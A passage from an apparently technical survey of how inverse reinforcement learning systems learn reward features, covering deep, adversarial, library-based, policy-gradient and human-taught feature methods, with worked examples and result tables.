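where μ_D(s) is the demonstrated number of visits to state s and E[μ(s)] the expected number. A further term penalises large weights. With no hidden layers, ∂r(s)/∂w is just the feature vector, and the formula becomes the difference in feature counts that the linear method uses.

The differences for individual states contain information that the feature counts lose. For example, if police are near half the time, the best linear fit predicts that the driver speeds 43% of the time, whether police are near or not.

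| Situation | Demonstrated share of moments | Predicted share | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, empty road | 13.4% | 28.7% | −15.3 |
| Slow, police near | 44.0% | 28.7% | +15.3 |
| Fast, empty road | 36.6% | 21.3% | +15.3 |
| Fast, police near | 6.0% | 21.3% | −15.3 |

The differences cancel when summed over "fast" or over "police near", so the linear learner stops here. Now suppose the same prediction comes from a network with a hidden unit max(0, fast − 0.5) and an output weight of −0.6. The unit also has a connection from "police near", whose weight is still zero. The unit is active only at high speed, so the gradient for that connection is −0.153 × −0.6, or about +0.09, while the gradient for every other weight of the unit is zero. As the connection grows, the unit responds more strongly to speeding near police than to speeding on an empty road, and the reward for speeding near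 police falls. A second hidden unit can then supply the bonus for speed.

### More demonstrations for simple rewards, fewer for complicated ones

Wulfmeier and colleagues compared a network with two hidden layers against GPIRL, using demonstrations in which 30% of the actions were random. In objectworld, GPIRL learned a good reward from few demonstrations. The network needed more demonstrations to do about as well, both in the training environment and in the transfer test. It also overfitted slightly more than GPIRL when there were many distractor features. GPIRL assumes that similar states have similar rewards, which is largely true in objectworld, whereas the network has to learn this from the data.

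That assumption is false in binary world, and the network clearly outperformed GPIRL there. It reconstructed the reward accurately with 128 demonstrations. GPIRL's reward was accurate for some of the colour patterns it had seen but inaccurate for unseen patterns, and it was too smooth overall. BNP-FIRL also did poorly, as expected of a method that has to list the patterns one by one.

Wulfmeier and colleagues argue that the network's need for more demonstrations will not matter much for robots that collect data automatically. That is reasonable for a car that records its driver all day, but less so for a robot arm that someone has to guide by hand. Bobu and colleagues later used the robot arm setting to compare deep IRL with features taught by people. The network does have a computational advantage over GPIRL. It computes a reward in the same time however many demonstrations it learned from,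 while GPIRL has to compare each state with every inducing point.

### From feature lists to raw maps

So far the network had received the same features as its competitors. Wulfmeier and colleagues then removed the precomputed distances and gave it a map recording only which object, if any, was in each cell. The network now had to learn the distances as unlisted features. It did this with convolutional layers, which apply the same small set of weights, or filter, to the neighbourhood of every cell. A filter that learns to detect a nearby object of colour 1 therefore detects one anywhere on the map.

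The network had five layers, the first two with 3-by-3 filters. Together, these two layers cover a 5-by-5 block, which is more than binary world requires. The block reaches two cells from its centre, so the network can only approximate objectworld's condition "within 3 cells of colour 1". With enough demonstrations, its performance still approached that of the network with precomputed features. It could not have outperformed that network, because the experimenters had computed the true reward from those same features.

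Robots now use the same approach on much richer maps. Wulfmeier's 2016 follow-up used the mean and variance of the laser points' heights in each cell, and whether the cell was visible, as inputs, according to *Inverse reinforcement learning for autonomous navigation via differentiable semantic mapping and planning* (2021). *Learning Implicit Social Navigation Behavior using Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) replaces handcrafted social features with a reward map that a network predicts from images and people's trajectories.

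*TravSUITE* (Triest, Shaban and colleagues, 2026) trains a network for off-road driving on two tasks. In the first, the network learns from 50-metre stretches of expert driving, using the difference between where the expert goes and where the planner goes. In the second, it fills in the parts of the map that the robot cannot see yet. The robot's own later measurements provide the correct answers, so nobody has to label anything. Filling in the map improved path planning whichever kind of map the network received. In tests on a real vehicle, combining it with estimates of risk reduced navigation errors by 80% and increased speed by 5%. These figures measure driving, and nobody knows the expert's true reward, so they don't establish which features the network learned.

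### Guided cost learning

For continuous control, Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, estimate the expected visits from samples instead of planning over every state. They work with costs c rather than rewards, so the quantity to minimise is

L = average of c(τ) over the demonstrations + log Z, with Z = ∫ exp(−c(τ)) dτ

If the program draws trajectories from a known distribution q, the sample average of exp(−c(τ))/q(τ) estimates Z. Each gradient step then lowers the cost of the demonstrations and raises the cost of the sampled trajectories, mostly those that currently have a low cost. This works badly if every sample has a high cost under the current function, because the samples then miss the undemonstrated motions to which the function wrongly assigns a low cost. The method therefore alternates between training a controller on the current cost and using the controller's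 motions as new samples.

The cost network had two hidden layers that fed into 20 or 100 learned features. In the simulated tests, it had 3,000 to 16,000 parameters and only 20 to 32 demonstrations to learn from, so Finn and colleagues added two penalties. One discourages abrupt changes in cost along a trajectory, and the other favors costs that fall steadily during each demonstration. The second penalty makes sense for reaching a goal, but not for behavior such as avoiding police while driving, which involves no steady progress.

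They then taught a PR2 robot to place a dish in a rack and to pour almonds into a cup, using 25 to 30 demonstrations by hand for each task. Their handwritten cost function for the dish task had cracked a plate. They tested the learned costs on new positions of the rack slot or the cup. In one test, the program continued to adjust the cost while the controller was trained at the new position. In the other, it trained a new controller on the finished cost.

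| Task and cost function | Controller trained while the cost adapts | New controller trained on the finished cost |
|---|---|---|
| Dish, neural network | 100% | 100% |
| Pouring, neural network | 84.7% | 34% |
| Pouring, no hidden layers | 0% | not tested |

The last row shows that pouring needed learned features. But the last column is the better measure of the reward itself, and by that measure the pouring reward usually failed. Finn and colleagues say that the learned costs tend to explain demonstrations of complex motions only locally.

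The recorded numbers did not include the cup's position, which could only come from camera images. A separate network, trained beforehand to compress and reconstruct the images, supplied the visual features. Finn and colleagues tried to learn the cost directly from pixels, but failed because the problem was too underdetermined. *Recursive Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) builds on guided cost learning and addresses earlier deep methods' need for long demonstrations and many training rounds.

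### Adversarial IRL

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn reward learning into a classification problem. A network called the discriminator estimates the probability that a step came from the demonstrator rather than from the learner's current policy π:

D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a | s))

The program trains the discriminator to distinguish the demonstrator's behavior from the learner's, then trains the policy to maximize the reward log D − log(1 − D), which equals f − log π(a | s), and repeats both steps. The function f learns whatever features currently separate the demonstrator from the learner. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review, compares this to an older statistical method that matches chosen averages of the data, except that here the discriminator's training determines which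 averages to match.

Without further restrictions, f ends up measuring how much better each action is than the alternatives in the training environment. In a maze, it rewards turning left at the wall, although the demonstrator turns left only because the goal is on the other side. To separate the goal from the route, Fu and colleagues split f into two networks:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

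The network h can capture the value a state has because it leads to a good one, which leaves g to represent what is good in itself. Fu and colleagues prove that the ideal g equals the true reward plus a constant if the true reward depends only on the state and the transitions are deterministic and satisfy a technical condition.

In their maze test, they moved the opening from one side of the wall to the other after training. Only the version with a state-only g reached the goal consistently. They also trained a reward on a simulated four-legged "ant" and then disabled two of its legs. With the learned reward, the ant found a new way to crawl forward and scored 130, compared with 316 when trained on the true reward. The other methods all scored below −40. However, a state-only g cannot represent preferences about actions, and on a standard running task it scored 892, compared with 1,840 for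 the unrestricted version.

Both transfer tests change how the agent can move but leave the goal unchanged. A network that had learned to reward reaching a particular spot would pass the maze test even if the demonstrator actually wanted an object located there.

Recent work mostly tries to make training more reliable. *Recovering Hidden Reward in Diffusion-Based Policies* (2026) describes adversarial methods as unstable and prone to mode collapse, in which the policy reproduces only some of the demonstrated behaviours. Several newer methods replace the discriminator with a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from data. *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (2026) drops the alternation and recovers the reward in a final step. Policies trained on its rewards had the best or nearly the best results on most of the maze and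 kitchen tasks tested.

### Many features fit the same demonstrations

Even with perfect optimisation, a network can learn the wrong feature. Suppose the laptop stands 0.5 metres along the table in every demonstration, and one hidden unit, max(0, h + b·l + c), should switch on when the hand, at position h, passes the laptop, at position l. The correct values are b = −1 and c = 0, but any b and c that satisfy 0.5b + c = −0.5 fit the demonstrations equally well. For example, with b = 0 and c = −0.5, the unit ignores the laptop and switches on when the hand passes a fixed point on the table.

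The values of b and c that the program finds depend on details unrelated to the person. If both start at zero, plain gradient descent always changes b by half as much as c, because l is always 0.5, and ends at b = −0.2 and c = −0.4. If someone then moves the laptop to 2 metres, the unit switches on at 0.8 metres. If the designer had recorded the positions in decimetres, the same procedure would have given b ≈ −0.96 and c ≈ −0.19, and the unit would switch on at 1.94 metres, which is nearly right. The demonstrations, the network and the fit to the training data are the same in both cases.

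A richer raw state makes this worse, since every recorded quantity that stayed constant or varied with the laptop's position provides another alternative. *Non-Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Successor Feature Matching* (2024) learns its features jointly with the policy and acknowledges that, without privileged information, there is generally no way to ensure that they can express the expert's reward. Good imitation doesn't show that the learned reward is correct either. In *IR³* (2026), which applies IRL to language models, policies trained on reconstructed rewards recovered 96–99% of the original model's gains, but the paper warns that a reconstructed reward can match the true one on average and still differ in the regions that matter most for training.

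More demonstrations with the laptop at 0.5 metres would add nothing, but one with the laptop elsewhere would rule out most of the wrong pairs. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to environments that differ in the effects of actions. The learner first cycles through all the available environments, then requests demonstrations in those where they should most reduce its uncertainty about the reward. It needed significantly fewer demonstrations to learn a reward that transferred.

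### Learning the features before the reward

Another way to narrow the choice is to learn the features first, from a task with far more data than the reward itself provides. Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, did this for five Atari games. Their network compresses four consecutive screens, a total of 28,224 pixel values, into 64 features. Most of its training is self-supervised, meaning that the correct answers come from the recordings. From the features, the network has to:

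- identify the action the player took between two screens;
- predict the features of later screens from the current ones and the actions;
- estimate how much time passed between two moments in the same game;
- reconstruct the screens.

The network also learns to predict which of two demonstrations is better. This information comes from outside the recordings, and in the experiments Brown and colleagues took it from the game scores. The program then freezes the features and learns only the 64 weights of a linear reward. The probability that someone prefers trajectory j to trajectory i is

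exp(w·Φⱼ) / (exp(w·Φᵢ) + exp(w·Φⱼ))

where Φ is the sum of the features along a trajectory.

Because the features no longer change, the program can compute Φ once for each of the 12 demonstrations. Testing a new set of weights then takes 12 short multiplications and no planning. A laptop produced 100,000 samples from the distribution over rewards in about five minutes. Standard Bayesian IRL would have needed more than ten hours of training on a graphics processor for each sample.

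The samples also provide uncertainty estimates. To evaluate a policy, the program measures its average Φ and multiplies it by every sampled w, which gives a distribution of predicted rewards. In Beam Rider, a policy that did nothing had a higher mean predicted reward (102.5) than a competent policy (57.6), because its games lasted much longer. But the 5th percentile of its predicted reward was −1,557, compared with 31.5 for the competent policy, which correctly indicated that it was risky. In Seaquest, the do-nothing policy looked good by both measures until Brown and colleagues added an example of it, ranked as bad.

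They also tested what each part of the feature training contributed. They trained one policy on the average of the sampled rewards and another on the most probable reward. The table gives the higher of the two game scores.

| Game | Best demonstration | Ranking task only | Self-supervised tasks only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 4,276 | 180 | 5,870 |
| Breakout | 32 | 410 | 367 | 393 |
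| Enduro | 84 | 479 | 0 | 488 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 675 | 683 | 735 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,482 | 396 | 1,119 |

Self-supervised features alone failed badly in three of the five games. Features that help predict the next screen are evidently not always the ones that matter to the player, and the rankings supplied much of the missing information.

Freezing the features can also prevent overfitting. In *Learning Contextually-Adaptive Rewards via Calibrated Features* (2025), rewards were more accurate when the learned features stayed fixed than when reward training kept adjusting them, particularly when data were scarce. But the reward can then use only the information in the frozen features. If none of the 64 features responds to enemy bullets, none of the 100,000 sampled rewards can account for bullets, and the spread between them doesn't reveal the omission. Brown and colleagues say that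 their safety bounds depend on good feature training, and they leave detecting missing features to future work.

### Features from pretrained vision and language models

Vision models trained on huge image collections now provide features that could not be learned from a few demonstrations. *CREStE* (Zhang, Sikchi and colleagues, 2025) uses two of these models to train a smaller network that produces an overhead map for a robot travelling through cities. DINOv2 provides features that distinguish kinds of surfaces and objects, and SAM2 separates individual objects. The smaller network learns to reproduce their outputs in the map, and IRL learns a reward from the map's features, so nobody has to list kerbs, grass or crossings in advance.

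Zhang and colleagues found that demonstrations alone gave too little guidance about which of these features mattered. Their system asks people to mark counterfactuals, which are alternative paths through the same scene that would be unacceptable. If the expert walked along a pavement beside a lawn, a counterfactual across the lawn shows that the surface matters. In tests in six urban environments, the robot needed 70% fewer human interventions per mission than with existing methods, and it completed a 2-kilometre route in an unfamiliar area with only one intervention. These tests measured the whole system, not the pretrained features separately.

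The choice of pretrained model matters a great deal. *Toward Planning Representations That Separate Task Structure from Visual Content* (2026) compares several as inputs to a policy as the surroundings look increasingly different. At the first level of change, an agent with DINOv2 features succeeded 72% of the time, compared with 52% for an agent that learned its features from scratch. Agents with features from two other pretrained models, I-JEPA and MAE, reached at most 47% and 35%. The test used policies rather than learned rewards, but a learned reward would presumably have the same problem if its features changed with the lighting or the wallpaper.

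Other systems use pretrained models to compare the current situation with a goal. *Intrinsic Robot Rewarding* (2026) describes several, including VIP, which rewards closeness to a goal image, and RoboCLIP, which compares behaviour with a video or a written description. *Rewarding DINO* (2026) feeds image features and the text of a goal into a small network that outputs a score. These methods can measure progress without a handwritten reward. But the goal "put the cup on the table" does not mention the laptop, so a preference about the cup's path around it still has to come from demonstrations or other human input.

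A designer can check whether a pretrained representation contains a particular feature by fitting a linear probe, which predicts the feature's value from a weighted sum of the representation's outputs. *What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success* (2026) uses such probes to look for estimates of how well a task is going in robot policies, and tests them separately on tasks they were not fitted on. A probe for the distance from hand to laptop would work the same way, but fitting it requires examples labeled with the correct distance, so the designer must already suspect that the distance matters.

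## Selecting features from a basis library or deriving them from the expert's policy

A probe can only test for a feature that somebody has already thought of. Two other approaches get explicit features from the demonstrations without a designer's list. One generates a large library of formulas and keeps those that seem to fit the expert's behaviour, and the other computes features directly from the expert's policy.

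### A library of polynomials

Baimukashev, Alcan and Kyrki (2024), in *Automated Feature Selection for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, fill the library with the state variables and every product of two of them, including squares. A state with d variables gives d + d(d + 1)/2 candidate features.

This simple library already contains some of the features that earlier methods had to construct. If "fast" and "police near" are each 0 or 1, their product is the speeding driver's missing conjunction. If h and l are the positions of a hand and a laptop along a table, then

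(h − l)² = h² − 2hl + l²

so three library features give the squared distance between them, wherever the laptop stands. But a polynomial cannot level off, so no choice of weights describes someone who cares about the laptop within 30 centimetres and is indifferent beyond that. The time gap to a patrol car, a distance divided by a speed, is not a polynomial at all.

Baimukashev and colleagues use a short proof to justify including no terms beyond products of two variables. They show that a policy that matches the expert's average for every variable and every such product also matches the means and covariances of the states the expert visits. This is a good argument for using these features to imitate the expert, but it is no reason to expect anyone's preferences to be quadratic.

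The library also grows quickly. The 36 numbers that describe the robot arm in the experiments of Bobu and colleagues would give 702 candidates, or 9,138 if products of three numbers are included. A few dozen demonstrations cannot determine that many weights, so the program has to discard most of the candidates before fitting the weights.

### Choosing by correlation

The selection rule starts from the maximum entropy model. Taking logarithms gives

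log P(τ) = w·f(τ) − log Z

so a trajectory's log-probability is a weighted sum of its features plus a constant. If the program knew the log-probabilities, it could check which candidates predict them. It estimates them as follows:

1. It pools the states from all the demonstrations and estimates how densely they cover each part of the state space.
2. It multiplies the densities of the states along each trajectory, treating them as independent, and takes the logarithm. This number is the trajectory's label.
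3. It adds up each candidate feature along each trajectory and computes the correlation ρ between these totals and the labels.
4. It ranks the candidates by the F-statistic, (n − 2)ρ²/(1 − ρ²) for n trajectories, and keeps the highest.

The program tests each candidate feature once and does not need to plan during selection. Ordinary maximum entropy IRL then fits the weights of the features that remain.

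The labels measure how typical a trajectory is, not exactly how good it is. An expert balancing a pole spends most of the time in the rewarded position, so the two largely agree. They differ for a driver who spends an hour a day in traffic jams but doesn't like them. The rule can also miss a feature that the expert controls perfectly. If someone keeps a cup exactly upright in every demonstration, its tilt never varies and so cannot correlate with anything.

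The origin from which positions are measured also affects how strongly a product feature correlates with the labels. Suppose that someone mildly prefers to keep the hand near the laptop, that the two positions otherwise vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, and that the labels are exact. With 200 one-step demonstrations, measuring both positions from their averages gives the product hl a correlation of 0.71 with the labels and an F-statistic of 198. Measuring them from a table edge five units away reduces the correlation to 0.10 and the F-statistic to about 2.

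Baimukashev and colleagues tested the method on three standard simulated control tasks, using 100 or 200 demonstrations from a policy trained on the true reward. The table gives the average true reward over ten test runs.

| Features | Pendulum | CartPole | Acrobot |
|---|---|---|---|
| State variables only | −467.8 | 8.4 | −500.0 |
| Random selection | −846.9 | 8.4 | −499.8 |
| Hand-picked | −214.1 | 92.9 | −500.0 |
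| Whole library | −220.8 | 114.7 | −132.3 |
| Selected by correlation | −216.8 | 454.9 | −134.6 |
| Training on the true reward | −157.0 | 500.0 | −73.5 |

The products matter, since the state variables alone fail on all three tasks. Selection made a large difference only on CartPole. On the other two tasks, the whole library scored about as well as the selected features, although the selected features brought the learner's states closer to the expert's. The hand-picked features got the worst possible score on Acrobot, so they are a weak baseline. Pendulum also suits the library, because its true reward is a sum of squares.

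### Rewards short enough to read

A second paper by Baimukashev, Alcan and colleagues, *Learning Transparent Reward Models via Unsupervised Feature Selection* (2024), adds products of three variables and improves the selection. The labels now use the density of pairs of consecutive states, so they partly reflect how one state leads to another. The program rescales every variable to mean zero and standard deviation one, which removes the problem with the origin. It also adds trajectories from a barely trained policy and labels them with values from the bottom tenth of the expert's range. A feature that the expert holds constant can now stand out because it varies under the barely trained policy. However, any incidental difference between the two policies can stand out too, and a user who has only demonstrations would need another source of bad trajectories.

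The tests used four walking robots in the MuJoCo physics simulator, with 100 to 150 demonstrations each. GAIL and AIRL are adversarial methods, and Fu and colleagues developed AIRL.

| Features or method | HalfCheetah | Walker2d | Hopper | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State variables only | 4,923 | 1,157 | 1,222 | 1,681 |
| Hand-made | 4,991 | 1,233 | 975 | 1,095 |
| GAIL | 2,186 | 872 | 628 | −389 |
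| AIRL | 5,264 | 1,856 | 1,289 | −1,189 |
| Selected features | 5,514 | 3,108 | 2,110 | 2,236 |
| Expert | 6,806 | 4,242 | 2,901 | 1,970 |

The selected features ranked first among the learned rewards on every robot, and they needed only 10 to 20 weights, compared with 609 in the adversarial networks. Baimukashev and colleagues attribute the advantage over those networks to the small amount of data, so the order might change with more demonstrations. The selected features' lead over the expert on Ant means little, because both scores vary by almost 1,000 between runs.

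The reward for HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, has twelve terms:

R = (1.59 − 0.03s₀ + 0.57s₁₁ − 0.06s₁₆ + 0.21s₀² + 0.21s₀s₁₁)s₈ + (0.31s₁ − 0.38s₂ − 0.83s₀s₂)s₆ − 1.24s₉² + 1.03s₁₀²s₅ + 0.57s₁s₃

The true reward pays for distance covered and penalises large motor torques. The recorded state contains neither, but it includes forward velocity, s₈, which determines the distance and has the largest weight in the learned reward. The s₈ term is easier to adjust than a neural reward would be. Doubling it and retraining raised the average speed from 0.12 to 0.17, and halving it lowered the speed to 0.09.

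The remaining terms, such as 0.57s₁s₃, are harder to interpret. They have no obvious counterpart in the true reward and may only describe how this expert runs. Over 150 trajectories, the learned and true rewards had a correlation of 0.78, so about 40% of the variation in one is unrelated to the other. All the demonstrations came from trained policies, and Baimukashev and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tried the method with people or real robots.

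*Beyond Pixels* (2026) replaces the fixed library with a search over formulas. An outer loop proposes a symbolic structure, and the program searches for its numerical parameters. The result is a shaping signal, an extra reward that guides learning. The paper proves that adding it leaves the best policy unchanged, so the signal can help a robot learn faster but cannot supply a preference that the underlying reward lacks.

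### Rewards that leave the expert nothing to improve

The second approach needs no library. If an expert's policy is the best of its kind, a small change to its parameters θ cannot increase the expected reward J, so the gradient of J is zero. Metelli, Pirotta and Restelli, in *Compatible Reward Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), use this condition in reverse and look for all the rewards that make the gradient zero. The gradient is

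∇J(θ) = Σ d(s, a) ∇log π(a | s) Q(s, a)

where d(s, a) is how often the expert takes action a in state s, with later visits discounted, and Q(s, a) is the total reward from taking it and then following the expert's policy. The program can estimate d and π from the demonstrations, which leaves linear equations in the unknown values of Q. Their solutions form a subspace, and any basis for it is a set of features.

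The speeding driver gives a problem with two states (empty road, police near) and two actions (fast, slow). As before, each moment is a separate choice and police are near half the time, so Q can be replaced by the immediate reward. Suppose that on an empty road she speeds whenever she has an impulse to, which happens with probability θ, and that near police she speeds only if the impulse comes twice, with probability θ². If speeding gains her g₁ on an empty road and g₂ near police, her average reward from speeding is

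J(θ) = ½(θg₁ + θ²g₂)

With her true gains of 1 and −2, this is largest at θ = 0.25. She therefore speeds in 25% of moments on an empty road and 6.25% near police.

The learner sees these frequencies but not the gains. Setting the derivative of J to zero at θ = 0.25 gives g₁ + 0.5g₂ = 0, or g₂ = −2g₁. There are four unknown rewards and one equation, so the solutions form a three-dimensional subspace. Two of the dimensions add the same amount to both actions in a state, which affects no choice. Subtracting the driver's average reward in each state removes them and leaves one feature:

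| Situation | Feature value |
|---|---|
| Slow, empty road | −0.25 |
| Fast, empty road | 0.75 |
| Slow, police near | 0.125 |
| Fast, police near | −1.875 |

The gain from speeding is correctly 1 on the empty road and −2 near police, even though nobody supplied a feature for speeding near police. The opposite gains, −1 and 2, also make the gradient zero, but they make θ = 0.25 the worst choice instead of the best. The second derivative of J is g₂, so requiring it to be negative rules them out.

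The learner had to know how her impulses work, though. In another one-parameter policy that fits the same frequencies, θ sets the odds of speeding, and the presence of police always cuts those odds to a fifth. Under that model, the zero-gradient condition gives g₂ = −3.2g₁. If the learner instead allows a separate probability for each state, the condition becomes g₁ = g₂ = 0, and no useful reward is left. The designer's assumptions now enter through the policy model instead of the feature list.

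### The full algorithm

On larger problems, Compatible Reward IRL works in five steps:

1. It fits a policy with adjustable parameters to the demonstrated actions. Copying actions in this way is called behavioural cloning.
2. It finds a basis for all the Q-functions that make the gradient zero, using only the state-action pairs the expert visited.
3. It subtracts the expert's average Q-value in each state, which turns each Q-function into an advantage function, a measure of how much better each action is than the expert's average.
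4. It computes how sharply J curves under each resulting feature. It discards features for which the expert is at a saddle point, reverses the sign of those for which the expert is at a minimum, and gives the most weight to those with the sharpest peaks.
5. It can assign a low reward to state-action pairs that the expert never visited.

Step 4 picks a reward that strongly penalises departures from the expert. Unlike FIRL, the method doesn't need to plan or know the effects of actions. But its features are lists of numbers, one for each visited state-action pair, so people can't interpret them as concepts like "police near".

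Step 3 also has a drawback, because an advantage function depends on the training environment. Fu and colleagues split their adversarial reward into two networks to avoid this problem. Metelli and colleagues argue that the advantage function transfers better than Q. That may be true, but Q transfers poorly, so the comparison doesn't show that the advantage function transfers well.

### Taxi, linear-quadratic control and car on the hill

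Metelli and colleagues mainly measured how quickly a new learner reached good performance when trained on the recovered reward. In the taxi problem, a driver on a 5-by-5 grid collects a passenger at one of four places and delivers them to another. With 100 demonstrations, training on the recovered reward was faster than training on the true one, whether or not the expert sometimes acted at random. Behavioural cloning was much more sensitive to the random actions.

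Learning speed is a poor test of whether a method has recovered the true reward, even when the learned reward beats the true one. The taxi's true reward includes 20 points that arrive only at drop-off, while an advantage function gives immediate feedback on every action. Metelli (2017), a master's thesis with the same title, also reports that more demonstrations from the noisy taxi expert could make the learned reward worse, because it did not penalise the expert's mistakes.

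In the linear-quadratic problem, the learner must bring a one-dimensional system back to zero, and the true reward penalises the squares of the state and the action. With a reward learned from 20 demonstrations by a precise expert, the learner got closer to the expert's control setting, and did so faster, than with the true reward. With a much noisier expert, it settled on a clearly different setting, although this hardly affected its score. An earlier method that also minimises the gradient recovered the true reward almost exactly when Metelli gave it the two squares as features. Compatible Reward IRL instead produced a reward that heavily penalised regions the expert avoided. Without the penalty in step 5, learning was slow and erratic, so much of the good performance seems to come from penalising the learner for leaving the regions the expert visited.

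In the third problem, a car has to reach the top of a hill quickly without going too fast. The expert sometimes acted at random during the demonstrations, but the learner still found a nearly optimal policy, in fewer rounds than with the true reward. Behavioural cloning did well only when the expert made no random moves. Metelli notes that the recovered reward looks very different from the true one and at first glance seems uninformative. The learner drove on the same hill as the expert, and the thesis leaves transfer to new environments as an open question.

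### Successors

*Option Compatible Reward Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) extends the method to experts who act through options, which are skills with their own stopping rules. It finds one subspace from the expert's actions and another from the stopping decisions, and keeps the rewards that lie in both.

Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, derive features from a policy without assuming that the expert has found the best one in a restricted class. They use the maximum entropy model, under which the probabilities of actions already contain information about rewards. A driver who speeds 73% of the time on an empty road and 12% near police has log-odds of 1 and −2, which are exactly her gains. In general, every reward that explains the policy at time t has the form

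r_t(s, a) = log π_t(a | s) + ν_t(s) − γE[ν_{t+1}(s′)]

for some function ν. Shehab and colleagues choose the ν for which the rewards at all times are weighted sums of as few features as possible. They write the rewards as the columns of a matrix and minimise its rank, or in practice a convex substitute for the rank. This works only if the person's priorities change over time. If they stay the same, one feature is enough, and that feature is the whole reward.

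Shehab and colleagues tested this on a 5-by-5 grid where an agent's interest in home and in water drifts over 50 steps. The method recovered two features with the same span as the true ones. Infinitely many pairs have that span, so they aligned the recovered features with the true ones before comparing them, which a real user could not do. In two new grids, one with barriers and one with cells that are hard to leave, the learned reward predicted behaviour almost as well as the true reward did, and better than maximum entropy IRL with the true features but fixed weights. The learner received the exact policy for these transfer tests. In a companion experiment on the same grid, a related algorithm needed 8 million demonstrations to find all five moments at which a reward changed, and found about one with 200,000.

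### One expert in one environment

Neither approach can distinguish what the expert wants from whatever else was constant in the demonstrations. If the laptop always stands 0.5 metres along the table, as in the neural-network example, the library feature hl always equals 0.5h, so h and hl have the same F-statistic. When the laptop moves, Compatible Reward IRL has no values for the new situation. It has to use those of the nearest visited states or penalise the situation for being new. The issue does not arise in the grids of Shehab and colleagues, because home and water stay in the same cells.

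More varied environments help with part of this. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which acknowledges that features will always miss something the expert cared about, describes a 2022 proof that rewards transfer if the demonstrations come from environments with linearly independent transition matrices. According to Villin and colleagues, two environments can be enough if actions' effects differ enough between them. For example, demonstrations with a slower arm could help separate the value of a place from the value of the route through it. But if the laptop is still at 0.5 metres, these demonstrations do not help to choose between h and hl.

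## Teaching one feature at a time with feature traces

The methods so far leave the learner to guess which of the many things that varied or stayed constant in the demonstrations mattered to the person, although she usually knows. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2021), in *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (FERL), proposed that a robot ask her to teach it the missing feature separately, and only then learn how much that feature counts. Bobu and colleagues (2022) extended FERL so that a person can also build a reward starting with no features.

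### How a trace becomes a feature

In a feature trace, the person moves the robot from a state where the feature is strong to one where it is absent, so that the feature's value decreases steadily. To teach closeness to a laptop, she places the robot's hand directly above the laptop and moves the hand away until she is comfortable with the distance. She repeats this in several directions and from several heights. She doesn't have to assign numbers to states, which people do unreliably.

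The program trains a neural network φ that takes the raw state and outputs the feature's value. For two states s and s′, the predicted probability that s has the higher value is

P(s ≻ s′) = exp(φ(s)) / (exp(φ(s)) + exp(φ(s′)))

Any two states on the same trace provide a training example, because the earlier one should have the higher value. The ordering loss adds up these examples, with s as the earlier state:

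L_order = −Σ log P(s ≻ s′)

If two values differ by 2, the pair adds 0.13 to the loss when it is in the right order and 2.13 when it is in the wrong order, so a few wobbles of the hand do little harm.

Ordering alone does not make different traces agree with each other. Suppose one trace starts just above the keyboard and another starts half a metre higher. The network could give the low trace values that fall from 3 to 0 and the high trace values that fall from 9 to 6. Both would be in perfect order, but a hand far from the laptop and high up would score worse than one just above the keyboard. FERL therefore assumes that all traces start at the same high value and end at the same low value, and adds a second loss over every pair of starts and every pair of ends:

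L_equal = −Σ [log P(s ≻ s′) + log P(s′ ≻ s)]

This has a minimum of 1.39 per pair when the two values are equal and rises to 2.25 when they differ by 2. The total loss is L_order + λL_equal.

A trace of 31 states, the average length in the 2022 experiments, contains 31 × 30 / 2 = 465 ordered pairs, so ten traces provide 4,650. Many of these are nearly redundant because neighbouring states on a trace are so similar. The ten traces also provide 45 pairs of starts and 45 pairs of ends, or 90 equivalence pairs. The program uses each equivalence pair five times and sets λ to 10, so that the 90 pairs count as much as 4,500 and the ordered pairs don't outweigh them.

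Some features do not simply go from full strength to zero along a trace. For example, a hand between two fragile objects is in a worse position than one far from both, but a better position than one directly above either. In such cases, the person can give a percentage for the start or end of a trace. If a trace starts at 30%, the program adds the other 70% of the feature's range to the starting state's value before comparing it with other starts. With a range of 0 to 10, the program adds 7, so the loss is smallest when the state's own value is 3. If a trace ends above zero, the program subtracts the stated percentage of the range from the end state's value.

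Because the losses use only the order of states, the learned values between the ends of a trace depend partly on the pace of the movement. Suppose a trace has three recorded states, at 0, 0.1 and 0.3 metres from the laptop. The ordering loss is smallest when the middle state's value is halfway between the other two, but if the feature fell evenly with distance, that value would be two-thirds of the way from the lowest value to the highest. Traces at different speeds can partly cancel this error. The remaining error could affect how much distance from the laptop the robot gives up for other things, such as a shorter path, but it would not stop the robot from moving away from the laptop.

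### Teaching in the middle of a task

The online version of FERL begins with a physical correction:

1. The robot follows the best path under its current reward, and the person pushes it.
2. The program estimates β from how efficiently the push changes the listed features. If β is below 0.1, the robot stops and asks for feature traces.
3. The program trains a network on the traces and adds its output to the feature list with a weight of zero.
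4. The arm returns to where it was before the teaching began, and the program goes back to the original push, which it can now interpret.
5. It updates the weights and plans a new path.

The zero weight in step 3 keeps the meaning of the feature separate from its importance. The robot learns from the traces what closeness to the laptop is, and from the push whether the person likes it. If the feature adds up to 6 along the planned path and 2 along the corrected one, a step size of 0.1 changes the weight from 0 to 0.1 × (2 − 6) = −0.4, and the robot starts to avoid the laptop.

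Bobu and colleagues change only the weight of the feature that the push altered most, which is the new feature once it has been taught. They based this on earlier evidence that people find it easier to correct one feature at a time. Changing only one weight also prevents a side effect of the push, such as lowering the arm a little, from changing the robot's preferred height.

### Teaching every feature first

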